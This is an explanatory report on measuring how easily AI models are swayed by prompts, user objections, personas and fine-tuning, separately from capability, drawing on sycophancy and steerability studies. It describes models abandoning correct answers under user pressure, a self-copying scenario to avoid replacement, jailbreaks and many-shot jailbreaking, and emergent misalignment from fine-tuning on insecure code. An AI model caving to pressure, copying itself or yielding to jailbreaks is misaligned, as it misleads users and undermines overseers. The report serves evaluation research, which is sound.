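# Measuring how easily an AI system is influenced, separately from what it can do

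## What susceptibility means and how it differs from capability

An AI system's susceptibility is how much a specified influence changes what it does. The influence may be an instruction, a user's objection, a web page the system reads, or further training. Capability is what the system can achieve. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) points out that evaluators have mostly measured capability. A system with a high test score may be very easy or very hard to sway.

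Take two invented models, A and B. Each answers the same 100 history questions and gets 80 right. After every right answer the user replies "I don't think that's right" and gives no reason. Model A abandons 2 of its 80 correct answers and Model B abandons 45. A ranking based on first answers puts the two level, but anyone choosing a tutor for a schoolchild would want to know about the 45. (If the user had offered evidence, some changes of answer might have been justified, which is a further question.)

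### The parts of an AI system

A language model is a program that takes in text, called the prompt, and computes the probability of each possible next fragment. Software picks a fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete. A system prompt is the part of the prompt that a developer or business writes beforehand and places ahead of what the user types.

Picking fragments at random, in line with their probabilities, is called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how random the picks are. Near zero, the same prompt nearly always produces the same reply, and at higher settings the replies vary. So a model often has a probability of giving each possible answer to a question, rather than a single answer. Any claim about what it can do therefore has to state the number of attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ in one attempt, then,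 as *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) sets out, its chance of at least one success in $k$ independent attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$. With $p = 0.05$, the model fails 95% of the time on a single attempt but has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts.

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine its probabilities for every prompt. Fine-tuning is additional training, usually on a smaller and more specialised set of examples, and it changes the weights, whereas a prompt does not. *MTI* (2026), a proposal for profiling the temperament of AI agents, builds on this difference. It separates a "Core" of architecture and weights, fixed once the model is in use, from a "Shell" of system prompt, temperature, available tools and conversation history, which anyone running the model can change.

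An agent is a language model running inside a program, called a scaffold, that feeds it information and carries out the actions it writes. The things it can operate this way, such as a web browser or a code editor, are called tools. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) argues that a model's answers to questions are a poor guide to what an agent built on it would do. In one example, a model is asked directly whether it would copy itself to avoid being replaced. An agent in the same position would learn of its replacement from one email among others about lunch plans and a fire safety policy, without being asked what it would do.

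### Three properties, one example

Capability is what a system can achieve on a task with specified inputs, tools and effort. Propensity is what it tends to do when it has several options. *Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a review of safety evaluations, makes nearly the same distinction between capability tests, which push a model to its limit, and propensity tests, which record what it does by default.

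Susceptibility is defined relative to a baseline, the system's measured behaviour without the influence under test. Let $p_0$ be the rate of some behaviour at baseline, or its baseline propensity, and let $p_1$ be the rate with the influence present. The simplest measure of susceptibility is $p_1 - p_0$. Low susceptibility is called resistance.

Suppose a shop tests four models as refund assistants. Capability is how often a model calculates the refund correctly. The propensity being measured is how often it grants a refund that the shop's policy forbids, and the influence is an angry customer.

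| Invented model | Correct calculations | Forbidden refunds, calm customer | Forbidden refunds, angry customer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90% | 5% | 10% | 5 points |
| Q | 70% | 5% | 10% | 5 points |
| R | 90% | 30% | 35% | 5 points |
| S | 90% | 5% | 60% | 55 points |

Q differs from P only in capability, R only in propensity and S only in susceptibility. If a shop tested only with calm customers, P and S would look identical. Whether P and R are equally susceptible depends on the scale. Both rates rise by five percentage points, but a rise from 5% to 10% doubles the rate, while a rise from 30% to 35% increases it by only a sixth.

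One could object that susceptibility is just another name for propensity. In *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026) write both capability and propensity as $p(v \mid \pi, \theta)$, the probability of a behaviour $v$ given features $\pi$ of the situation and properties $\theta$ of the system. The relevant features for a capability are demands, such as the number of digits in a sum, while those for a propensity are incentives, such as a moral justification in the prompt or a hint that someone is watching. A propensity in this sense is the whole curve of how the probability changes with the incentives, and the effect of the angry customer is part of that curve.

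The objection is fair mathematically. But most propensity tests report a single rate, and two curves can pass through the same point and then diverge, as those of P and S do. A separate word for how the rate changes keeps that change from being confused with the rate itself. Voudouris and colleagues themselves say that demands and incentives may not be the only principled way to divide up the features of a situation.

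### Triggers, manifestations and masks

Philosophers call properties like susceptibility dispositions. An untouched wine glass is fragile because it would break if someone struck it. The blow is the trigger and the breaking is the manifestation. On the simplest analysis, a thing is disposed to do M in condition C if and only if it would do M if C occurred. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) collects the standard counterexamples to this analysis, and each has a rough counterpart in AI testing.

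A carefully packed glass no longer breaks when struck, though it seems as fragile as before, because the packing masks its disposition to break. Voudouris and colleagues compare this to putting a model behind a safety filter, which may stop every harmful reply but changes the system under test to the model plus the filter. A filter can also mask susceptibility. A product may show no response to pressure because the filter discards every reply in which the model gave in.

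A model can also look susceptible when it isn't. The philosopher David Lewis imagined a man who hates styrofoam and tears apart any styrofoam dish he hears someone strike. The dish breaks when struck, but it isn't fragile. Random sampling can make a model look susceptible in a similar way. Suppose a model samples each reply independently and has a 70% chance of answering each question correctly, whatever the user says. Of the questions it first gets right, it will get about 30% wrong when asked again. If the user objected in between, the model will seem to have caved in, although the objection had no effect.

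In other cases, the trigger creates the disposition. For example, a device detects that a conductor is about to touch a dead wire and makes the wire live just before contact. Similarly, a system that learned from each conversation could become easy to influence during a test meant to measure how easily it is influenced.

Philosophers still dispute whether a glass protected by packing material is disposed to break when struck. Some say it is instead disposed to break when struck *without packing*. An evaluator doesn't have to settle this dispute to include the conditions in a claim, as in "abandons correct answers when a user objects, with the output filter off".

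### Powers to change and powers to undergo change

Philosophers have long treated being changeable as a property in its own right. Aristotle, in *Metaphysics*, distinguished the power to produce change in another thing, such as a builder's skill, from the power of being acted on, such as an oily thing's capacity to burn. He also listed "a state of insusceptibility to change for the worse". Locke, in *An Essay, Book II, Chapter XXI*, called the two kinds of power active and passive. For example, fire has a power to melt gold, and gold has "a power to be melted".

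Capability looks like an active power, the power to cause change, and susceptibility like a passive one, the power to be changed. This is an interpretation, and neither Aristotle's theory nor Lewis's depends on it or supports any particular test. Aristotle's insusceptibility covers only change *for the worse*, which is closer to what a developer wants than resistance to all change, since a model that nothing could influence would also ignore corrections. A passive power also needs something to act on it. In *Finkish Dispositions*, Lewis considers a disc that would cause in him a sensation of yellow, and says that we may call the disc disposed to influence him, or him disposed to respond, or both. Similarly, if a persuasive message changes 40% of a model's answers, that figure depends on the message as much as on the model. To compare two models, an evaluator has to apply the same influence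 to each.

AI evaluation has no agreed terms for susceptibility and capability. Voudouris and colleagues complain that their field uses "capability", "propensity", "skill" and "ability" interchangeably. *PropensityBench*, a test of agents, reserves "propensity" for the likelihood that a model pursues harmful actions if it has the power to. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, treats resistance as a kind of capability. It defines "natural capability" as the success rate on a task with no added help, and "resilience capability" as the success rate after the experimenters have planted false answers to the preliminary steps. In this report's terms, the gap between those two rates measures susceptibility to false context.

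### Where the means of action come in

A system also needs the means to act. In *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues trace an AI system's effects on the world back to their causes. The effects come from the system's behaviours, meaning what it actually does and in what context. Those behaviours depend on its capabilities, propensities and affordances. Affordances are the resources and opportunities for action that the system's surroundings offer, such as internet access.

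The framework divides capabilities into three kinds based on affordances. Absolute capabilities are everything the system could do given any affordances. Contextual capabilities are what it could do right now with the affordances it has, so a model that can browse the web lacks this contextual capability while offline. Reachable capabilities also include what it could do after obtaining more affordances for itself. In the paper's example, GPT-4 might fail to add two six-digit numbers unaided but could open a calculator on the web. Granting internet access therefore enlarges the contextual and reachable sets but doesn't change the absolute set. In a later report on loss of control over AI, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) describe capabilities and propensities as intrinsic to a system, and its affordances, permissions and deployment context as extrinsic.

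This scheme has no separate category for susceptibility, but one of its examples shows where it would fit. Sharkey and colleagues note that GPT-3.5 usually declined to write harmful content, although users could obtain it with a "jailbreak", a prompt designed to get round the refusal. They conclude that the model had the capability and a propensity not to use it. One successful jailbreak is enough to prove that the model can produce the content. To measure susceptibility, meaning how easily the jailbreak overcomes the model's refusals, an evaluator needs to compare the rates of harmful replies with and without it.

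A single change can also give an agent new affordances and expose it to new influences. A browser lets an agent do more, and it also lets the writers of web pages show the agent text. If the agent's behaviour changes once it has the browser, either the new affordances or the text could be the reason.

### Two hard cases

Following an instruction is both a skill and a way of being influenced. In *Capabilities*, Beverley, Limbaugh and colleagues (2024) define capabilities as dispositions that people have an interest in seeing realised, and they include a patient's responsiveness to a doctor's instructions. By that definition, any welcome susceptibility is a capability. But a confident quack may exploit the same trait, and it would be odd if whether it counted as a capability depended on who was speaking.

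It works better to measure susceptibility and capability separately than to classify a behaviour as one or the other. Suppose a system prompt tells a model to reply in French. The share of French replies rises from 0% to 95%, and 60% of those replies are grammatical. The 95-point rise measures susceptibility to the instruction, and the 60% measures capability in French. The two are not fully independent, because a model that knows no French will show no rise, and its inability will look just like resistance from the outside. Distinguishing inability from resistance requires separate numerical methods.

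The phrase "on its own" is another hard case. Capability and propensity can't be defined as what a model does on its own, with susceptibility as what happens when something interferes, because a language model with no input produces nothing to measure. Locke denied that a billiard ball acts when a cue sets it moving, because the ball only passes on motion it has received. By that strict a standard, no reply to a prompt would count as the model's own act either. In *Extended Intelligence*, Barack and Jaegle (2022) argue that the disposition to perform tasks always belongs to an agent in a context, never to an agent alone, much as a battery needs a wire and a socket to light a bulb. They conclude that intelligence is incommensurable among agents. Evaluators can accept the premise and still compare two models in the same context, provided they claim nothing about other contexts.

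Context can matter a great deal. *EigenBench* (2025), a method for comparing how well models' behaviour fits a set of values, scored five models under each of five persona prompts, including neutral, utilitarian and corporate ones. The persona accounted for 79% of the variance in the scores and the model for the other 21%. Those shares depend on the personas chosen, and the model's share would surely have been larger if the five prompts had been nearly identical. Even the neutral scores, though, were measured under a prompt.

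"On its own" therefore has to mean "under a stated baseline". A report that Model B gets 80 out of 100 questions right on its own means that it does so with a particular system prompt and temperature, without tools, in a new conversation, before anyone has objected. With a different system prompt, the model might get only 70 right, leaving fewer correct answers for an objection to overturn.

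## Choosing the influence, the baseline and the controls

An evaluator has to settle seven things before testing susceptibility. For the history tutor that abandons correct answers when a pupil objects, the specification might read:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Channel (the route the influence takes) | Conversation |
| Source (who seems to exert it) | A pupil who claims no expertise |
| Direction | Away from the correct answer |
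| Dose (how much of it) | One objection, with no reason given |
| Target behaviour | The final answer changes from right to wrong |
| Population of cases | History questions the model first answers correctly |
| Baseline | The same conversation and request for a final answer, without the objection |

Model B abandoned 45 of its 80 correct answers after the objection. Suppose it abandons 5 of the 80 when the pupil only asks for a final answer. The evaluator can then conclude that one unexplained objection from a pupil raises Model B's rate of abandoning correct history answers by 50 percentage points. This is much more informative than "Model B is susceptible", because changing almost any row of the table can change the number.

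### What each choice changes

Much of the evidence comes from research on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy or its own judgement. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google with about 760,000 replayed conversations. Each replay contained a question, an answer already in place (usually the model's own), one line from the user and a request to answer again. The control was the same conversation with only the user's line deleted. If $r_i$ is the share of replays of question $i$ in which the answer changes after the line, and $c_i$ the share in which it changes without the line, the effect over $N$ questions is

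$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(r_i - c_i).$$

On 240 short moral stories, which models looked susceptible depended on the type of objection. GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 points more often than in the control when the user asserted the opposite verdict fairly confidently, but only 5 points more often when the user mildly disputed the answer without proposing another. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increase was smaller for the opposite verdict (13 points) than for the mild dispute (22 points). Across ten models, the rankings under the two types of objection had an average correlation of −0.01, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation.

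The choice of questions matters just as much. Huang and Zhang first had each model answer every story 21 times. On stories where Claude Sonnet 5 gave the same verdict all 21 times, the opposing opinion had an effect of 17.5 points. On the ten stories where its verdicts were most divided, the effect was 91.7 points. The average over all 240 stories was 25.5 points because the model answered most of them consistently. A test with half its stories from the unanimous group and half from the most divided group would have given about 55 points for the same model and opposing opinion.

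Models also change their answers unprompted, so the measurement needs a baseline. On the harder arithmetic problems in the study, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its answer up to 26% of the time with no objection. Asking the question in a new conversation is a poor substitute for the deleted-line control, because models tend to stick to an answer already in the conversation. Fresh answers therefore vary more, which makes the objection's effect look smaller than it is.

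Source and dose are easy to confuse with other features of a prompt. SycEval, a sycophancy test from 2025, strengthens its objections in four steps: a bare objection, a claim of expertise, an invented justification and an invented citation. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) ran these steps on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. The share of replies that followed the user rose from 59% to 62% with the claim of expertise, then to 78% with the justification. The second, larger rise may reflect a larger dose, but the justification was also the first step at which every version of the objection named a particular answer.

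The same flaw affected SycEval's comparison of objections made before and after the model answers. At the two weakest steps, only the early objection named an answer. Gupta and colleagues added a late objection that also named one. On multiple-choice questions, Llama followed the user in 28.2% of samples after the original late objection, 44.0% after the early one and 77.1% after the late one that named an answer. Naming an answer therefore added 48.9 points and early timing subtracted 33.1, whereas in the original comparison early timing would have appeared to add 15.8. The estimated effect of timing reversed in this way in three of the five model and task combinations tested, but not for the small model Qwen3-4B.

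### Controls

Adding an influence to a prompt also makes it longer, so one control is to add neutral text of equal length instead. In another of Gupta and colleagues' tests, the user proposed a wrong answer with an invented argument, and Llama gave up its correct answer in 59.5% of samples. The rate was 68.2% when the user also asked for a concise reply, an apparent effect of 8.7 points. But it was 70.0% when the user replaced that request with a neutral sentence of nearly the same length, "I have been looking at this particular question again this evening". Compared with the neutral sentence, asking for concision changed the rate by −1.8 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

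Filler isn't always neutral, though. This sentence suggests that the user has thought hard about the question, which may be why it moved Llama by 10.5 points. It moved two small Qwen models by at most a little over one point. Using several fillers would help separate the effect of length from the effect of content.

Medical trials use placebos for the same reason, and a placebo can overturn a result. In *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026), a study of a small French-trained model, putting relevant French–English vocabulary before English test questions raised scores by 2.33 points, while unrelated vocabulary raised them by 2.60. A placebo can itself be flawed if it removes something the model needs. *Form, Not Content?* (2026), a study of models that repair code, kept the task and layout fixed and replaced only the informative block with empty content. Its first pilot placebo had destroyed the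 task, and the researchers had to register a correction.

Another control is to endorse the model's answer instead of objecting to it. If an objection makes the model change its answer more often and an endorsement makes it change less often, the model is responding to the direction of the remark. If both make it change more often, perhaps any remark would. The evaluator can also reverse the question, as Huang and Zhang did by asking both whether an action was wrong and whether it was acceptable. A consistent model answers "yes" to exactly one of these, but pressure often made models more inclined to say "no" to either. If a model first judges an action acceptable, this drift towards "no" looks like a change of verdict when the evaluator asks only "Was it acceptable?", and can hide a real change when the evaluator asks only "Was it wrong?" Averaging the results from the two questions removes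 much of this bias, but not all of it if the model already answers one of them the same way every time.

Repeated runs are necessary because a single answer can miss a real tendency. Gupta and colleagues point out that a model that gives in 20% of the time still resists in its most likely reply, so a test that records only that reply will show a rate of 0%. They took 20 samples per question. When they reran one condition from scratch, the effect of naming an answer was 13.5 points, compared with 14.1 the first time. Such a rerun checks for random variation, but not whether the result depends on the questions or the wording.

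An evaluator needs cases held back from the design of the test. If they try many wordings and keep the one with the largest effect, some of that effect is probably luck. Choosing cases because the influence worked on them would also make the test circular. Huang and Zhang reworded all their lines, then tried the new versions on 80 new stories without further changes. In the original test, correlations between rankings were 0.86 higher within each type of objection than between the two types. On the new stories the difference was 0.65, which is smaller but still clear.

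### When harmless rewording looks like influence

Changes to a prompt that should make no difference can still change a model's score. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reviews work by Sclar and colleagues, who found that formatting alone changed the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an older model, by up to 76 points. Mizrahi and colleagues compared paraphrased instructions on 20 models and 39 tasks, using more than 6.5 million test instances. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reports that paraphrasing changed the models' ranking as well as their scores. An evaluator who compares one neutral prompt with one persuasive prompt may therefore be measuring only the difference in wording.

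Some of this apparent sensitivity comes from the scoring. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, gave seven models the same questions in 12 templates. On school science questions, the accuracy of Gemma-2, a small Google model, ranged from 25% to 90% when software scored the answer options by the probabilities the model gave them. The standard deviation across templates was 28 points, but it fell to half a point when a second model judged whether the written answers were correct.

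Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artefact of scoring. They make a good case for average scores, but gains and losses can cancel in an average, and susceptibility tests often count changes to individual answers. Their own data are less reassuring about those changes. Human annotators checked the answers to a sample of questions from six tests, each asked using 12 templates. For 27% of the questions, at least one harmless rewording changed whether the answer was correct, even though the models ran without random sampling.

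The remedy is to write several versions of both the influence and the control. If five neutral wordings produce forbidden refunds at rates between 4% and 12%, a rate of 14% with an angry customer is weak evidence of an effect, while 45% is strong evidence. Rewording can also affect a comparison between models. Gupta and colleagues moved an instruction about the answer format from the user's objection to the original question. On the same 36 questions, this raised caving by 19 points in one small Qwen model and lowered it by 8 in another. The difference between the models isn't significant under the strictest statistical correction, but the effect also depended on the model in a second experiment, which used free-form questions and replaced one of the two models. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends publishing at least the exact template, the sampling settings, the order of the items, the number of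 prompt variants and the rule for combining them.

### A study of moral role-play

*Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (Costa, Alves and Vicente, 2025) used repeated runs to separate a model's response to an influence from its random variation. The researchers told 15 models to play each of 100 characters, such as "a senior tour guide specialized in Himalayan flora". In each role, a model answered the 30 questions of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, a psychological survey about care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, with ratings from 0 to 5. Each model was asked every question ten times per character at a temperature of 0.1, which makes 30,000 requests per model.

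For persona $p$ and question $q$, let $\bar y_{pq}$ be the mean of the repeated ratings and $u_{pq}$ their standard deviation. Robustness is the inverse of the average spread within a persona:

$$R = \frac{1}{\bar u}, \qquad \bar u = \frac{1}{|P||Q|}\sum_{p,q}u_{pq},$$

where $|P|$ is the number of personas and $|Q|$ the number of questions. Susceptibility is the spread of the persona means, averaged over questions:

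$$S = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_q s_q,$$

where $s_q$ is the standard deviation of the means $\bar y_{pq}$ across personas. An invented example with one question, three personas and three repeats shows the calculation.

| Persona | Ratings | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army veteran | 3, 4, 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Schoolteacher | 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Street artist | 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 1 |

The average spread within a persona is $(1+0+1)/3 = 0.67$, so $R = 1/0.67 = 1.5$. The persona means are 4, 3 and 2, and their standard deviation is 1, so $S = 1$.

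This $S$ differs from susceptibility as defined elsewhere in this report, which is the change from baseline. If role-play raised all three means by a point, $S$ would still be 1. The researchers also asked the models the same questions without a persona, but $S$ doesn't use those answers. They used only one role-play instruction, so we can't tell how much the results depend on its wording. Because they dropped any persona for which a model failed to give a valid rating on some question, not every model is scored on the same set of personas.

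Robustness varied about 33-fold, from 3.27 for DeepSeek V3 to 107.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. This gap looks dramatic because robustness is the inverse of the average spread in ratings. That spread was 0.31 rating points for DeepSeek V3 and 0.009 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so even the least robust model was fairly steady at this low temperature. Susceptibility varied only 1.6-fold, from 0.66 for GPT-4o mini to 1.04 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

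The correlation between susceptibility and the logarithm of robustness was about −0.03, so a model that repeats itself reliably in one role may still change a lot between roles. But with only 15 models, the data are compatible with any correlation from about −0.5 to +0.5, by the usual approximation. The correlation was +0.27 in an earlier version of the paper, which used a partly different set of models and rescaled measures.

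### How noise inflates the spread

Random variation can leak into $S$, because each persona's mean is an estimate from a limited number of ratings. With $n$ independent repeats, the expected variance of the estimated means is

$$\mathbb{E}[s_q^2] = \tau_q^2 + \frac{1}{n}\,\overline{\sigma_q^2},$$

where $\tau_q^2$ is the true variance between personas and $\overline{\sigma_q^2}$ is the average variance of single ratings within a persona. Even if personas had no effect at all, so that $\tau_q$ was zero, noisy ratings would give different means and a positive $S$.

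In the three-persona example, the average variance within a persona is also 0.67. Dividing by the three repeats gives 0.22. Subtracting that from the observed variance of 1 leaves 0.78, so the corrected susceptibility is $\sqrt{0.78} = 0.88$ rather than 1.

With ten repeats per question, noise inflates $S$ only slightly in Costa and colleagues' data. For DeepSeek V3, the noisiest model, the correction would lower $S$ from 0.698 to about 0.691 if the noise were spread evenly across questions, and somewhat further if most of it came from a few. With a single run per question, the same noise would have raised $S$ to about 0.76. Because noise inflates $S$ most in the least robust models, too few repeats can also create a spurious negative correlation between robustness and susceptibility.

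### Does training set the two properties separately?

Costa and colleagues suggest that susceptibility comes mainly from pre-training, a model's long first stage of training on a large body of text, and robustness mainly from post-training, the later work that turns the model into an assistant. Their evidence is that model family accounts for 96% of the variance in the logarithm of robustness, while model size has no systematic effect. Susceptibility differs little between models, shows no family pattern and rises only mildly with size within families. They reason that developers post-train their models differently but pre-train them on similar text.

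The pattern also fits other explanations. Models from one developer can share pre-training data and architecture as well as post-training methods, so we can't tell which of these is responsible for a difference between families. The narrow range of susceptibility may be partly due to the test, since all the models played characters from one list and answered on the same short scale. Any model that can play a deeply religious character will probably give high ratings on purity.

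A training experiment is more informative. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) measured robustness ($R$) and susceptibility ($S$) in four models before and after fine-tuning them on insecure computer code. Robustness fell by 75% on average, and by 60% in a control group fine-tuned on secure code. Since fine-tuning is a form of post-training, this supports the idea that post-training can strongly affect robustness. But insecure code also raised susceptibility by 70% on average, more than the 57% gap between the least and most susceptible of the 15 original models, so pre-training doesn't permanently determine susceptibility.

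A weaker version of the claim might still be true, namely that ordinary post-training changes robustness much more than susceptibility. This pattern appeared when Costa and Vicente used gentler training settings to fine-tune two Qwen models on harmful medical, financial and sports advice. Susceptibility rose by only 4–16%, while robustness fell by 38–47%. To test whether ordinary post-training has a similar effect, researchers could put one pre-trained model through several kinds of post-training, apply one kind to several pre-trained models, and compare how much $R$ and $S$ change in each case.

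## Measuring how far prompts move a model

Costa and colleagues measured how widely a model's answers spread across personas. That spread doesn't show which way a particular prompt moves the answers, or how far from baseline. Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, built a benchmark at IBM to measure both. By steerability they mean the extent to which prompting can shift a model's behaviour in a chosen direction. (Other researchers use the word for a user's success in reaching a goal, which is a different quantity.)

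### A steerability benchmark

The benchmark uses a collection of statements published by the AI company Anthropic. Each statement expresses a trait, such as agreeableness or a political leaning, or its opposite. Miehling and colleagues split the statements for each trait into one group for steering the model and another for testing it, so that a model can't score well just by matching a test statement to one in its prompt.

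To measure the baseline, researchers show the model test statements and ask whether it would say each one. "Yes" to a statement that expresses the trait and "no" to one that expresses its opposite both count towards the trait, so a model that says "yes" to everything scores in the middle. The answers give a profile, which is a probability distribution over scores from 0 to 1. Answers to clear-cut statements count for more. Each answer has a weight of $2(c-0.5)$, where $c$ is the dataset's confidence in the statement's label, so a statement that could equally well express the trait or its opposite has no weight.

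The researchers then add $k$ steering statements to the system prompt, under the words "You abide by the following principles", and repeat the test. The number $k$ is the dose. To compare profiles they use the Wasserstein distance $W$, the smallest average distance that probability must travel along the scale to turn one profile into the other. The steerability indices for the two directions are

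$$\gamma_k^+ = \frac{W(p,\hat p^+) - W(p_k^+,\hat p^+)}{W(\hat p^+,\hat p^-)}, \qquad \gamma_k^- = \frac{W(p,\hat p^-) - W(p_k^-,\hat p^-)}{W(\hat p^+,\hat p^-)}.$$

Here $p$ is the baseline profile, and $p_k^+$ and $p_k^-$ are the profiles after $k$ statements for or against the trait. The extremes $\hat p^+$ and $\hat p^-$ are the profiles of a model whose answers all express the trait or all express its opposite. The numerator is how much closer the prompt moved the model to the extreme. An index of 0 means the model didn't move, and a negative index means it moved away from the extreme.

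The formula simplifies if all the profiles come from the same questions. No profile can lie beyond an extreme, so the distance to the extreme is then the difference between two averages, and the index is the change in the average score divided by the full range. If we replace each profile with a single rate, $\gamma^+$ becomes $p_1 - p_0$, the difference used in the refund example.

### Asymmetry and room to move

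In 2024, Miehling and colleagues tested six small models from Meta, IBM and Microsoft and found that they tended to move further away from a trait than towards it. After one steering statement, Llama 3 8B moved an average of 0.22 when steered towards the trait and 0.56 when steered away from it. For IBM's Granite 7B, the figures were 0.05 and 0.16.

Some of this asymmetry may come from where the models started. Many baselines were far from the middle, and a model can't move past the end of the scale. Since Llama 3 8B moved up by 0.22 and down by 0.56, its average baseline must have been between 0.56 and 0.78. If it was 0.60, the model used 55% of the room above it and 93% of the room below. If it was 0.72, the model used about 78% in both directions, and the asymmetry disappears. Miehling and colleagues describe the index as relative to the room a model has at baseline, but they divide by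 the full range, so the index doesn't correct for where a model started.

*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) reports a similar ceiling effect in models whose internal activity the researchers altered directly. Values that a model already expressed strongly, such as benevolence, had little room to rise. Part of any such pattern may be an artefact, because a baseline score that is too high by chance makes the measured rise too small.

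### Differences, shares and odds ratios

Correcting for how much each model's rate could still rise can reverse a ranking. Suppose a prompt raises the rate of some behaviour from 0.60 to 0.80 in Model A and from 0.90 to 0.98 in Model B. The odds of a behaviour with probability $p$ are $p/(1-p)$, and the odds ratio is the odds after the influence divided by the odds before it. Model A has the larger rise in percentage points (20 versus 8), but Model B has the larger odds ratio (about 5.4 versus 2.7).

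| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Rate before and after | 0.60 → 0.80 | 0.90 → 0.98 |
| Difference (the steerability index) | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Share of remaining room | 50% | 80% |
| Odds before and after | 1.5 → 4 | 9 → 49 |
| Odds ratio | 2.7 | 5.4 |

Model A is more steerable according to the difference, and Model B according to the share and the odds ratio.

Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) argue for odds ratios in *Propensity Inference*, a UK AI Security Institute study of how 12 features of a model's environment affect its tendency to act in ways that people haven't approved. They point out that a rise from 1% to 5% and a rise from 50% to 54% are both four points, although the first is a much bigger relative change. The odds ratios are 5.2 and 1.2. Changes from 1% to 2%, 5% to 10%, 33% to 50% and 96% to 98% all roughly double the odds, and the researchers think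 it desirable to treat them as equal. The odds scale also makes it easier to combine influences. Adding 20 points to a rate of 90% would give an impossible probability, but the researchers can add up the effects of all 12 features on the logarithm of the odds and always get a possible one.

Another advantage of comparing odds is that it treats rises and falls symmetrically. If Model B falls back from 0.98 to 0.90, its odds shrink by the same factor of 5.4 by which they grew. Measured as a share of the room available in each direction, the rise was 80% and the fall is only 8%.

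Absolute change matters more when the cost depends on the number of cases. In the refund example, an angry customer raised the rate of forbidden refunds from 5% to 10% in Model P and from 30% to 35% in Model R. The odds ratios differ (2.1 and 1.3), but with 10,000 angry customers, each model would grant 500 extra refunds. The share of remaining room is useful when nearly every reply must comply, because it measures how much of the gap a prompt has closed.

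Odds ratios have weaknesses too. Near 0% and 100%, they depend on very few answers. For example, 98 successes in 100 give odds of 49, while 99 give odds of 99. Pooling easy and hard questions can also understate the effect on every one of them. Suppose a prompt multiplies the odds by 9 on each of two questions, raising one rate from 10% to 50% and the other from 90% to 98.8%. The average rate rises from 50% to 74.4%, which is an odds ratio of only 2.9. At a minimum, evaluators should publish the rates before and after adding the prompt, so that readers can calculate all three measures.

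### Asymmetry from a neutral start

A model that picks each of two options half the time has equal room to move in both directions, so a ceiling effect can't explain any asymmetry. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) looked for asymmetry in such cases. They gave models from five families a choice between two options, first with no cue, then with a short cue favouring option A, and then with the matching cue favouring option B. One cue was a sentence saying the user would be happy if the model favoured a certain group. They defined steerability towards an option as the change in its log-odds, and asymmetry as the difference between the two steerabilities. They added half a response to each option's count to keep the odds finite.

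The choices came from dilemmas about which group of people to save, a test of social bias called BBQ, and a set of everyday moral dilemmas called DailyDilemmas. On average, a cue changed the choice rate by 12 to 18 percentage points, depending on the test, while rerunning the baseline changed it by only 1 to 2.5 points. Among cases with no detectable preference at baseline, 44% in the rescue dilemmas and 39% in BBQ were significantly asymmetric. Correcting for the large number of comparisons lowered these figures to 43% and 29%. The uncorrected figure for DailyDilemmas was only 9%, but neutrality is harder to define there because the two options appeal to different values.

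A model's baseline preference didn't predict its asymmetry well. Its strength accounted for about 16% of the variation in the size of the asymmetry. Models with stronger preferences were easier to push away from them on BBQ, but easier to push further toward them in the rescue dilemmas.

Some cues moved models away from the option they favoured. This happened in 18% of the significant effects in the rescue dilemmas and 11% in BBQ. In one dilemma, DeepSeek saved six old people over five young people by default, but when a cue favoured the old, it saved the young in six runs out of eight. GPT-5.2 without reasoning moved the wrong way in 73% of its significant BBQ effects. A model like this is susceptible, since the cues change its choices, but hard to steer. An average that ignores the direction of each change would not show that the model is hard to steer, and a signed average could hide its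 susceptibility because opposite changes cancel.

Some recent studies don't compare each direction with a baseline. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (Samway, Takagi and colleagues, 2026) had models rate government actions that restrict rights, from 1 (strong rejection) to 5 (strong endorsement). Its steerability score is the gap between a model's average rating when told to defend government authority and its average when told to defend individual rights. In English, the mean gap was 3.10 out of a possible 4. But Claude Sonnet 4 averaged only 2.4 when told to defend government authority, while Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, rose from 2.27 without a persona to nearly 5 under the same instruction. The gap alone doesn't show how far a model moved in each direction. Gemma's gap must be mostly upward movement, because it rose by about 2.7 points and could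 have fallen by at most 1.27.

### Dose-response curves

A dose-response curve shows how an effect changes as the dose rises, which an index measured at a single dose can't show. Miehling and colleagues plotted their indices against the number of steering statements. More statements usually moved a model further, and the curves for more advanced models levelled off sooner, perhaps because those models could infer the persona from the first few statements. But some curves reversed, most noticeably for Microsoft's Phi-3 medium, so that further statements reduced the effect. The researchers suggest that defences against many-shot jailbreaking, an attack that fills the prompt with examples of bad behaviour, may also counteract a long list of steering statements.

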